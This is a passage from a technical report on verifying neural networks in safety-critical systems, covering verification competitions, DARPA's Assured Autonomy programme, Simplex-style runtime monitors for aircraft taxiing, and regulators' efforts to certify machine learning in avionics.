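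The effect on individual answers was larger. Once the organisers accepted near misses as counterexamples, 51 proofs from NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT and 382 from SobolBox were rescored from correct to incorrect. Some of these proofs may still have been valid, because a property can hold exactly but fail once its limits are loosened slightly.

In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample's input now has to obey the limits exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed a proof. Two tools can therefore earn full points for opposite answers to the same query. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that no setup can settle such borderline cases for every machine.

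Faster verification can also be less exact. PyRAT ran on ordinary processors in 2025 and on a machine with a graphics processor in 2026. Its developers now promise soundness under floating-point arithmetic only on ordinary processors, so the promise probably doesn't cover all of its 2026 results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) proposes verifying the code itself. It presents 912 test problems in SV-COMP's format, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. The problems are written in C so that ordinary software verifiers can analyse the rounding.

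### Proofs that others can check

A tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, but one that reports a proof just has to say so. Some verifiers can now write out a proof for a separate program to check. For the absolute value network from the first section, a verifier shows that y never exceeds 1 by assuming y > 1 and looking for a contradiction. When x is positive, the constraints are

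x − 1 ≤ 0, y − x = 0 and 1 − y < 0.

Adding them gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory set of linear constraints has a similar proof, though the constraints may need to be multiplied by suitable numbers first. The verifier can record these numbers for each case, along with the list of splits. A checker then only has to multiply, add and confirm that the splits cover every possibility. The checker can be far smaller than the verifier, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the verifier. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz published a method of this kind in 2022.

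Long searches produce long proofs, which is presumably one reason for work such as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026). The VNN-COMP organisers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal, as they did the year before. Such a rule would be hard for the leading tools to meet, because they calculate their bounds in floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors, but it would deal with the missing answers much more thoroughly than SoundnessBench can.

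Engineers would also like to use these results inside a proof assistant, as one step in a proof about a whole system. Daggitt (2026), who announced VNN-LIB 2.0, explains that the obvious way of doing this fails because just writing down a network with tens of millions of weights can crash a proof assistant, and a property of an image can involve millions of variables and constraints.

### Closed loops at ARCH-COMP

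VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation. Researchers proved the ACAS Xu properties the same way, and so did not notice the collisions. A separate event, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control a physical system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. ARCH-COMP does not rank its entrants.

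Each benchmark combines a network with equations of motion and a range of starting states. At each control step, the tool calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach, and it checks that the system stays safe or arrives at a goal. In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the tool has to prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The table shows how long each tool needed for a proof, with a dash where there is no result.

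| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, robustly trained | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | – | – | not proved |

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons each, far fewer than many networks in VNN-COMP. They are hard to verify because each one runs repeatedly, and the overestimates build up from one run to the next. A controller that balances a pole on a cart, for example, acts every 0.02 seconds, so it runs 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA verified this benchmark, and only after its developers shrank the range of starting states to 40% of its width in each direction. The navigation results also show that certified training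 is useful beyond image classifiers, since CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times faster than the ordinary one.

The answers depend on how a tool models the system. In a single-pendulum benchmark, immrax found that the controller fails, while the other three tools proved that it works. The benchmark has the controller react at fixed intervals, but immrax models it as reacting continuously.

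Progress is slower than at VNN-COMP. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the results were essentially unchanged, although JuliaReach became much faster on several problems. There is still no equivalent of VNN-LIB, and the specifications come as plain text.

### Use outside the research community

The clearest sign of wider use comes from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB and sponsors VNN-COMP. Its *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the winning tool from within MATLAB, on networks and properties in the contest's formats. MathWorks added the feature in its first release of 2026. Many control engineers already work in MATLAB, so the feature probably matters more for adoption than another improvement in speed. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, has contributed a benchmark on predicting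 when parts will wear out.

There is less evidence of interest elsewhere. In January 2026 the organisers ran a half-day class at AAAI, a large AI conference, for people who wanted to propose a benchmark or enter a tool. No team from an AI laboratory entered that summer, although NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on a method for GPT-type language models, the laboratories' main products.

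## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

In 2017 DARPA set up the Assured Autonomy programme to find out how engineers could show that a driverless vehicle was safe. Entrants in VNN-COMP and ARCH-COMP receive each network with a property to prove, but engineers who build such a vehicle have no list of properties and no full description of what its cameras will see. The programme's researchers proved what they could in advance and relied on runtime monitors for much of the rest.

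### Continual assurance

An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, had produced formally verified software for unmanned aircraft, but learned components raised new problems. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy on 16 August 2017. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said in the announcement that existing assurance methods assume a system stops learning once it is in service (DARPA, 2017). NASA's engineers had encountered the same assumption when they tried to certify a learning controller for the F-15.

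One alternative was to run trials until the vehicle had shown that it was at least as safe as one with a human operator. This takes far too long when failures are rare. If a vehicle fails with probability r on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is below one in a million, engineers need about three million runs without a failure. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Neema (2017) cited an estimate for cars of 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare disasters.

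The programme's aim was "continual assurance". DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines this as assurance that engineers provide provisionally when they design a system, then monitor and update in operation as the system and its surroundings change. Neema called the evidence for a learned component "conditional". For example, results from daytime tests might support a safety case only while the vehicle operates in daylight, so an onboard system has to check that this condition still holds.

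### Targets, money and teams

Neema divided the research into three areas: design and verification, monitoring and safe learning, and safety cases that software could re-evaluate during operation. Separate teams supplied the test vehicles. The schedule ran from 2018 to 2022 in three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for the programme in 2018, $17.5 million in 2019 and a request for $25.6 million in 2020.

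Neema also gave bidders some targets, as illustrations rather than requirements:

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities describing the system being verified | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in it | none | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing for monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the safety case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
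| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth as many | a hundredth | a thousandth |

Meeting the last target would have meant assuring a vehicle with 10 to 100 physical trials. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), an account of the first phase, gives no figures to compare with any of these targets.

That account highlights work on three vehicles. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a taxiing aircraft. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle. HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on the Polaris MRZR, a small off-road vehicle. It had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles, using a learned component that classified points from the vehicle's laser scanner as ground or not ground. HRL combined computer-checked proofs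 about mathematical models of such components with a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle deviated from the model.

Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, led another team, which included four universities. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes plans to train provably correct networks, generate tests automatically, and write monitors in Copilot, a language Galois had created with NASA.

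### Why the teams did not rely on proofs about the network

Aviation software has to meet its requirements and do nothing else. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may contain a function that isn't in the requirements.

Code coverage is a weak check on a neural network, because a single test can run all of the network's code, while its behaviour depends on the weights. Darren Cofer led the Collins team, which also included Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) concluded that neither code coverage nor formal methods could yet rule out unexpected behaviour in a learned component. The team therefore accepted that the network might behave incorrectly and tried to prove that the system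 around it would keep the aircraft safe.

Cofer classified monitors by what they check. A monitor can check whether an input resembles the training data, whether the neurons are active in a pattern associated with errors, whether the output stays within fixed bounds, or whether the vehicle is close to danger. The last two kinds of monitor can be ordinary programs with written requirements, so engineers can verify them in the usual way.

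### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs are based on the Simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) credits to Sha and others. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

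The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the vehicle out of danger indefinitely. At each check, the monitor calculates Reach(x), the set of all states the vehicle could get to from its current state x before the next check, whatever the unverified controller does. The rule is

if Reach(x) lies entirely inside R, leave the unverified controller in charge; otherwise switch to the safe one.

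Suppose the vehicle starts in R. Whenever a check succeeds, the vehicle will still be in R at the next check. If a check fails, the vehicle is still in R, so the safe controller can take over in time. By induction, the vehicle is always safe, whatever the network's size or design.

The proof depends on R, on the model of how the vehicle moves, and on the monitor having the correct current state. If R is too small, the vehicle is safe but keeps switching to its less capable controller. If the network and the monitor both rely on the same faulty sensor, the monitor may not detect the danger.

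Researchers have varied the design. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies it to autonomous vehicles, with a monitor that switches to the safe controller when the positions the vehicle could reach overlap an obstacle or the possible positions of another vehicle. Phan and colleagues point out that in the traditional version, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version can return control to the network, and it retrains the network while the system runs. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance verification of the safe controller with checks during operation, so both controllers can be neural networks. In one of their case studies, this arrangement provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the networks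 sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The floating limiter on NASA's F-15 was similar to Simplex, with the conventional controller as the fallback. Auto GCAS is also similar, but its unverified controller is the pilot, and it takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) stresses that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

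### A proof about a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, uses a neural network to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway as it taxis. The network takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the line. Researchers at Berkeley analysed the system with their VerifAI toolkit, and Collins built monitors for the same task on Boeing's taxiing platform.

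Researchers at Stanford carried out a detailed proof about a network for this task, with money from NASA and the National Science Foundation rather than DARPA. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) A simple formula turns the network's two estimates into a steering angle φ:

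φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Here p is the distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. An aircraft 5 metres to one side and parallel to the line steers 3.7 degrees back towards it. The position and heading then change according to

p ← p + vΔt sin θ and θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed, L is the distance between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step.

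The team wanted to prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, and that it would move towards the centre. Both properties are easy to write in terms of p. The allowed inputs are much harder to define, because the network receives 128 pixels and nobody can write down which combinations look like a runway.

A generative model took the camera's place. The researchers trained a generative adversarial network, which pits two networks against each other. One, the generator, produces images, and the other tries to distinguish them from the training images. After training on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, the generator could draw the view from any position and heading. It also takes two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂, which account for details such as how much of a painted dash is visible. The team then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate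 the generator, because their verifier could not handle the original, and joined it to the taxiing network:

(p, θ, z₁, z₂) → generator → image → taxiing network → estimates of p and θ.

The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and a range for each one is easy to choose. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway went as follows:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
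2. For each cell, use bound propagation with branch and bound to find the lowest and highest steering angle that any of the generated images could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might enter next.
4. Mark the cells that lie off the runway. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked cell, and repeat until there are no more to mark.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway. The unmarked cells covered the whole width of the runway for reasonably small heading errors. The marked cells on the runway represented an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no time to turn. For the second property, the team calculated which states the aircraft could later reach from any position on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds the possible states had shrunk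 to a small region near the centreline, and they stayed there.

The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. To see how much it missed, the researchers used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The worst match had the line at the runway's edge at a slightly wrong angle, which is reassuring as far as the training images go. After a first attempt at verification, the team found that extreme values of z₁ and z₂ often gave distorted images, so they narrowed the specification by limiting both to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, which removed 36% of the combinations. The correction was reasonable, and their measure of how well the generator covered the training images hardly changed, but as with property 2 of ACAS Xu, the engineers decided what to prove partly by looking at the results.

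The difference between the simulator's images and a real camera's matters more. All the training images showed the same 200 metres of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications, including shrinking each image from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, which reduces it from 216,000 numbers to 128.

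### Monitors for the same task

Time of day was what the Collins team used to make its networks fail. The researchers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network, and a fourth watched the network's inputs:

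- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's velocity over time. This was the preferred estimate.
- The vision monitor looked for the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor worked from measured accelerations, for use when the first two were unavailable.
- The confidence monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. It helped to decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary slowdown or stop.

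One program chose the most trustworthy estimate. Another, the contingency manager, chose between normal speed, slow and halt based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and so applied formal methods here to the switching logic rather than the network.

The slow command avoids a good deal of unnecessary stopping. An aircraft that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it drifts sideways by about

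(v²/2a) × sin θ.

If an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second is 10 degrees off its heading and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it drifts about 2.2 metres sideways before it stops. At half the speed it drifts about 0.5 metres. Slowing down gives the network time to recover, and the monitors time to produce a more certain result, before the aircraft has to stop on the runway.

In Collins's demonstrations, the monitors stepped in when the badly trained networks steered wrongly, and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or the rate of false alarms, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how often it does. DARPA also reports tests on a small aircraft. When an obstacle appeared, the assurance software detected it and steered around it. When somebody obscured the camera's view or added noise to it, the aircraft stopped until it was safe to continue.

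Cofer asked whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft can usually stop safely, which it cannot do in the air. The aircraft probably still needs the network even if GPS and edge detection can find the centreline, because a monitor can be less precise. It only has to detect when the aircraft is heading for the edge, while the network has to steer well. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), for example, requires the aircraft to taxi within 2 metres of the centreline, which is much stricter than staying on the runway.

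### A standard for runtime monitors

Aviation had a standard for this kind of design before the programme produced any results. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), known as F3269-17, covered unmanned aircraft with functions too complex for ordinary assurance. Cofer followed it, treating the neural network as the complex function. ASTM's revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped the restriction to unmanned aircraft. It presents run-time assurance, the industry's term for a system of monitors and fallbacks, as an alternative to assurance at design time. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that included staff from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the thinking behind the revision in their paper.

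Under the standard, the complex function can be software that was not developed to aerospace standards. The monitoring parts must reach whatever level of assurance a safety assessment requires, according to the scope published by the AI Standards Hub. Cofer said a further goal was for the FAA to let a manufacturer change the complex function later without recertifying the whole aircraft. This would be a large advantage for a learned component, because engineers often retrain networks.

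Military certification has a similar gap. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) consider it difficult or impossible to certify neural network controllers under the US military's airworthiness criteria. Their paper, *Bridging the Gap*, examines how run-time assurance and a structured safety argument could help. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls run-time assurance the most likely route to certification in the near term, until researchers can prove properties of neural network control systems. Collins has continued to work with regulators on these questions.

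### The underwater vehicle

Northrop Grumman's vehicle had to inspect equipment on the seabed without a map of the area. Stopping and waiting for instructions is a poor fallback because communication is unreliable and missions are long. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes work on verification of the networks, monitors for unfamiliar inputs, and software that supports engineers from training to the safety case.

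The monitors used conformal prediction, which scores how unusual a new input is and compares it with the scores of examples held back from training. If k of n such examples are at least as unusual, then

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

With 1,000 examples and k = 12, p is about 1.3%. If the new input came from the same source as the examples, a value this low would occur about once in 77 inputs, so a run of low values strongly suggests that conditions have changed. The network's training is then a poor reason to trust its answer, though the answer may still be right.

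DARPA reports that learned components significantly reduced the time and energy needed for the test mission, and allowed one mission to do what would usually take several. These are benefits of autonomy rather than evidence of safety. Vanderbilt also built a small land robot that moves much like an underwater vehicle, so others could try the tools.

### What came after

The programme was meant to produce public tools, and *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems (LE-CPS)*, on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, collects them. Two verifiers from universities in the programme became well known among researchers. Vanderbilt's NNV, which still competes in VNN-COMP, calculates the set of outputs a network can produce. Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania, converts a network with S-shaped activation functions into the kind of equations engineers use for physical systems,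 so that existing tools can analyse the whole closed loop.

The people have probably mattered more than any one tool. Taylor Johnson of VNN-COMP helped lead Vanderbilt's project. Cofer's team and Boeing moved on from taxiing to collision avoidance, and *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites their paper on a flight test of a collision avoidance network with run-time assurance. The two teams also analysed a Boeing collision avoidance network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Cofer (2023) reports that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but Marabou found a case in which it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Verification was still useful alongside run-time monitors because a proof attempt can expose a fault before anybody flies.

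In June 2022, when Assured Autonomy was due to end, DARPA invited proposals for *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*. Its researchers combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and facts. The programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, told Intelligence Community News that this combination was the key to trusting autonomous systems. ANSR's approach puts rules inside the learned system, rather than in monitors outside the network as the Collins team did. This could give verifiers something closer to a written requirement to check.

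There is little sign that Assured Autonomy changed what the military uses. After the first phase, Neema said important work remained before the technology was ready to deploy. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists the programme among the projects it follows, but its *Assured Autonomy* (2022) only summarises the programme without evaluating it. DARPA, DOT&E and the contractors name no fielded system that uses the programme's results. Work on similar safeguards has continued on research aircraft, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers their use on VISTA, a modified F-16. Its method, control barrier functions, adjusts each command just enough to keep the aircraft within a safe region instead of switching to another controller.

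## Certifying machine learning in aircraft

A research aircraft such as VISTA can fly with a neural network that no regulator has certified, but an airliner cannot. The airliner's manufacturer must show that all the software on board does what it should, and the accepted way of showing this assumes that people wrote the software line by line. Regulators in Europe, the United States and Brazil have spent much of this decade working out what to accept instead. They have approved very little so far, and the functions nearest to approval only advise or warn the pilot.

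### How regulators approve avionics software

Engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed. The worst plausible effect sets the function's design assurance level (DAL), from A to E, which determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. The rules for software evidence are in DO-178C, the successor to the standard that NASA's F-15 engineers had so much trouble with. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) calls DO-178C the primary document that American, European and Canadian authorities use to approve software in commercial aircraft.

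| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every branch, and every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every branch |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement |
| E | None | No requirement |

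At levels A to C, engineers must trace every piece of source code to a requirement. At level D, they mostly test the finished software against its main requirements and don't have to trace the code.

DO-333, a supplement published alongside DO-178C in 2011, lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. The method of proof has to be sound, and the engineers have to justify every assumption behind it. If they prove a property of the source code, they also have to show that the compiled program preserves it. They still have to run some tests on the aircraft's computer.

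### One requirement, two processes

Take a simplified requirement for a landing aircraft: warn the crew if the distance needed to stop is longer than the runway that remains. In the conventional process, an engineer refines this into a calculation. An aircraft moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v²/2a,

and the program should give a warning if d is greater than r, the remaining runway. A programmer writes a few lines of code, each of which traces to the calculation or the comparison. At 70 metres per second and a braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, d is 980 metres. A tester therefore checks that the program warns with 900 metres left and stays silent with 1,100.

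Suppose the programmer also added a rule that silences the warning below 20 metres per second. Neither test would run that rule, so the coverage report would reveal code without a requirement. Under DO-333, the engineers could instead try to prove that the program gives a warning exactly when v² > 2ar, for all speeds, braking rates and runway lengths in the allowed range. The proof would fail. One counterexample is an aircraft moving at 19 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared with 100 metres of runway left, which needs about 180 metres to stop but gets no warning.

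Suppose the engineers instead train a network to predict d from several thousand landings, because the real distance also depends on weight, flaps and the state of the runway. The original requirement still applies, but the chain from it to the code is gone. No weight in the network stands for the braking rate, and a reviewer who reads the code finds only multiplication and addition. Cofer said in a 2023 presentation that neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices traceable to a requirement.

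Code coverage doesn't help either, as the Collins team had already concluded. If the data contained few landings at low speed, the network might learn something much like the programmer's silent rule, and no report would show it. A verifier could find the fault, but only if somebody first wrote down an accuracy requirement, such as

|f(v, a) − v²/2a| ≤ 30 metres for all allowed v and a.

This works when there is a formula to compare the network with. If the only record of stopping distances on wet runways is a set of measured landings, the engineers do not know the right answer for other conditions.

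Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much more limited avionics hardware. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) notes that the converted network may behave slightly differently, which is a further practical difficulty. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, proposed replacing the broken chain with a new one that connects requirements, data, software, training and test results. They described their proposal as common-sense steps rather than a magic recipe. European regulators had already started to build something similar.

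### EASA, Daedalean and learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI roadmap in 2020, in which it asked how to prepare to certify AI systems and which standards and methods it would have to develop. It worked on the technical side with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera-based systems for pilots.

Their first joint study set out "learning assurance", in which engineers show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and training, as they do for errors in writing software under ordinary development assurance. They also show that the trained network performs well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. EASA called the study a first major step and singled out its W-shaped development cycle.

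The W is a variation on the V diagram that aerospace engineers know well. In the V, work runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The W adds a second V for preparing data, training the network and checking it. Engineers then put the trained network into the aircraft's software and test it again.

In a second study, EASA and Daedalean applied these ideas to visual traffic detection, in which a network finds other aircraft in camera images. They examined the complete system, including the software that tracks an aircraft from one image to the next and a monitor for images unlike the training data, and assessed the hazards from failures. This was a much harder case than the stopping distance because nobody can write a formula for what an aircraft looks like.

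### ForMuLA and the remaining life of a part

In April 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of formal methods for learning assurance. The study's neural network estimated the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings taken over time. If the estimate is too high, a worn part stays in service, and if it is too low, an airline replaces a good part.

The benchmark that Collins gave VNN-COMP covers the same task, with three kinds of property. One is local robustness to small changes in some of the readings. An "if-then" property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. Monotonicity comes from engineering knowledge: if a part shows more wear, its remaining life should not go up. For a recorded set of readings x, in which xᵢ measures wear, a version of this property is

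if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1.2xᵢ and the other readings stay the same, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

For example, if the network predicts 100 hours at a vibration level of 5, it must not predict more than 100 hours at any level between 5 and 6. Because x is fixed, f(x) is a constant, so existing verification tools can check the property.

Monotonicity is a more useful property than local robustness here because it reflects how parts wear out. But a network that wrongly predicts 100 hours at every vibration level still satisfies it. Each proof also covers only changes around one recorded set of readings, so engineers have to repeat it for many recordings, and this still does not cover the readings between them.

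According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods as one acceptable way to meet its objectives, along with runtime monitors and automatically generated test data. ForMuLA did not lead the agency to require proofs. A separate two-year EU project, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to show that a network meets the objectives. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* notice lists the project's members as Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

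### EASA's guidance becomes a rule proposal

EASA developed its guidance in a series of concept papers. The first, in 2021, covered AI that assists a person (Level 1). The second, in March 2024, added Level 2, in which the AI acts or decides under human oversight. The proposed third issue, dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds Level 3, advanced automation with little or no human intervention, and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. These AI levels describe the human role and are separate from the DAL, which measures how bad a failure could be.

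Much of the guidance concerns data. Engineers have to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, check that their datasets meet that definition, and record how they produced each version of the network. They also have to explain the network's output, and pilots need a different explanation from engineers and auditors.

One objective, LM-04, asks for a measurable bound on how much worse the network might perform on new data. The simplest such bound comes from testing alone. If a network fails on a share p of n independent test cases, then with confidence 1 − δ its true failure rate is at most

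p + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

If 1% of 10,000 test cases fail, the bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence is about 2.5%. This may be enough for advice that a pilot can ignore, but it is far from the one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour that regulators expect for catastrophic failures. The bound also assumes that future flights resemble the test cases, so it depends on the description of unseen data that Wing found hard to justify.

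EASA has therefore kept networks out of the most critical software. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in components at level A or B. Manufacturers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

EASA's concept papers are not law, but EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. These cover Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI, and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations.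 Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has asked for stricter limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as saying that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions. A strict version of this rule would exclude most neural networks. EASA is more lenient and expects additional safety measures where engineers cannot fully explain a network.

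### The FAA's 2024 roadmap

The FAA started later. It met with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards first" and the American one "applications first". The FAA prefers to use existing rules wherever they work, begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, and write general guidance after it has seen real projects.

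The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The first approvals are to cover only learned AI. Like EASA, the FAA has postponed the problem of systems that keep learning in flight, which NASA faced with the F-15.

The main trial involved Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot and uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Kyle Ford of Collins told a 2025 industry panel that the function offered nothing new and that the aim was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, details of the data and training, and test results. After more than a year, the two agreed on how this evidence could show compliance.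 The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses for novel certification questions.

The function is at level D, where DO-178C does not require engineers to trace each piece of code or measure coverage. The trial therefore avoided much of what makes networks hard to certify. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) had argued that a low-criticality network could meet the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how engineers develop it. The Collins agreement supports that argument, but it is only weak evidence that the same approach would work at level C, and no evidence that it would work at level A.

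The FAA has also funded research into overarching properties, an alternative to working through a list of objectives. The manufacturer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system behaves as intended, and that anything else it does is harmless. Paul, Prince and colleagues tried this on a system that uses AI to align an aircraft with the runway. The third property is the hardest to show for a neural network, because engineers have no list of what else it learned. Another FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

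### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

DO-178C can be used internationally because both the US and European regulators accept it. In 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to write an equivalent standard for machine learning. SAE calls the committee G-34, and EUROCAE calls it WG-114.

The committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021. It concluded that existing standards didn't cover systems whose behaviour comes from data, and listed the consequences for requirements, traceability, unintended behaviour and explanation. In December 2024 it published a taxonomy of AI techniques for aircraft and air traffic management (EUROCAE, 2024).

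The standard itself, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983, treats one or more networks and the data processing around them as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent". For the runway warning, the process in the draft would go roughly as follows:

1. Decide what the constituent has to do, for example predict the stopping distance to within 30 metres, and in which conditions.
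2. Set quality criteria for the data, collect it, and divide it into sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. Design and train the network.
4. Check that the requirements are correct and complete, and that the data and the trained network meet them.
5. Build the network into the aircraft's software or hardware under the existing standards, such as DO-178C.
6. Check that the installed version performs as well as the trained one.

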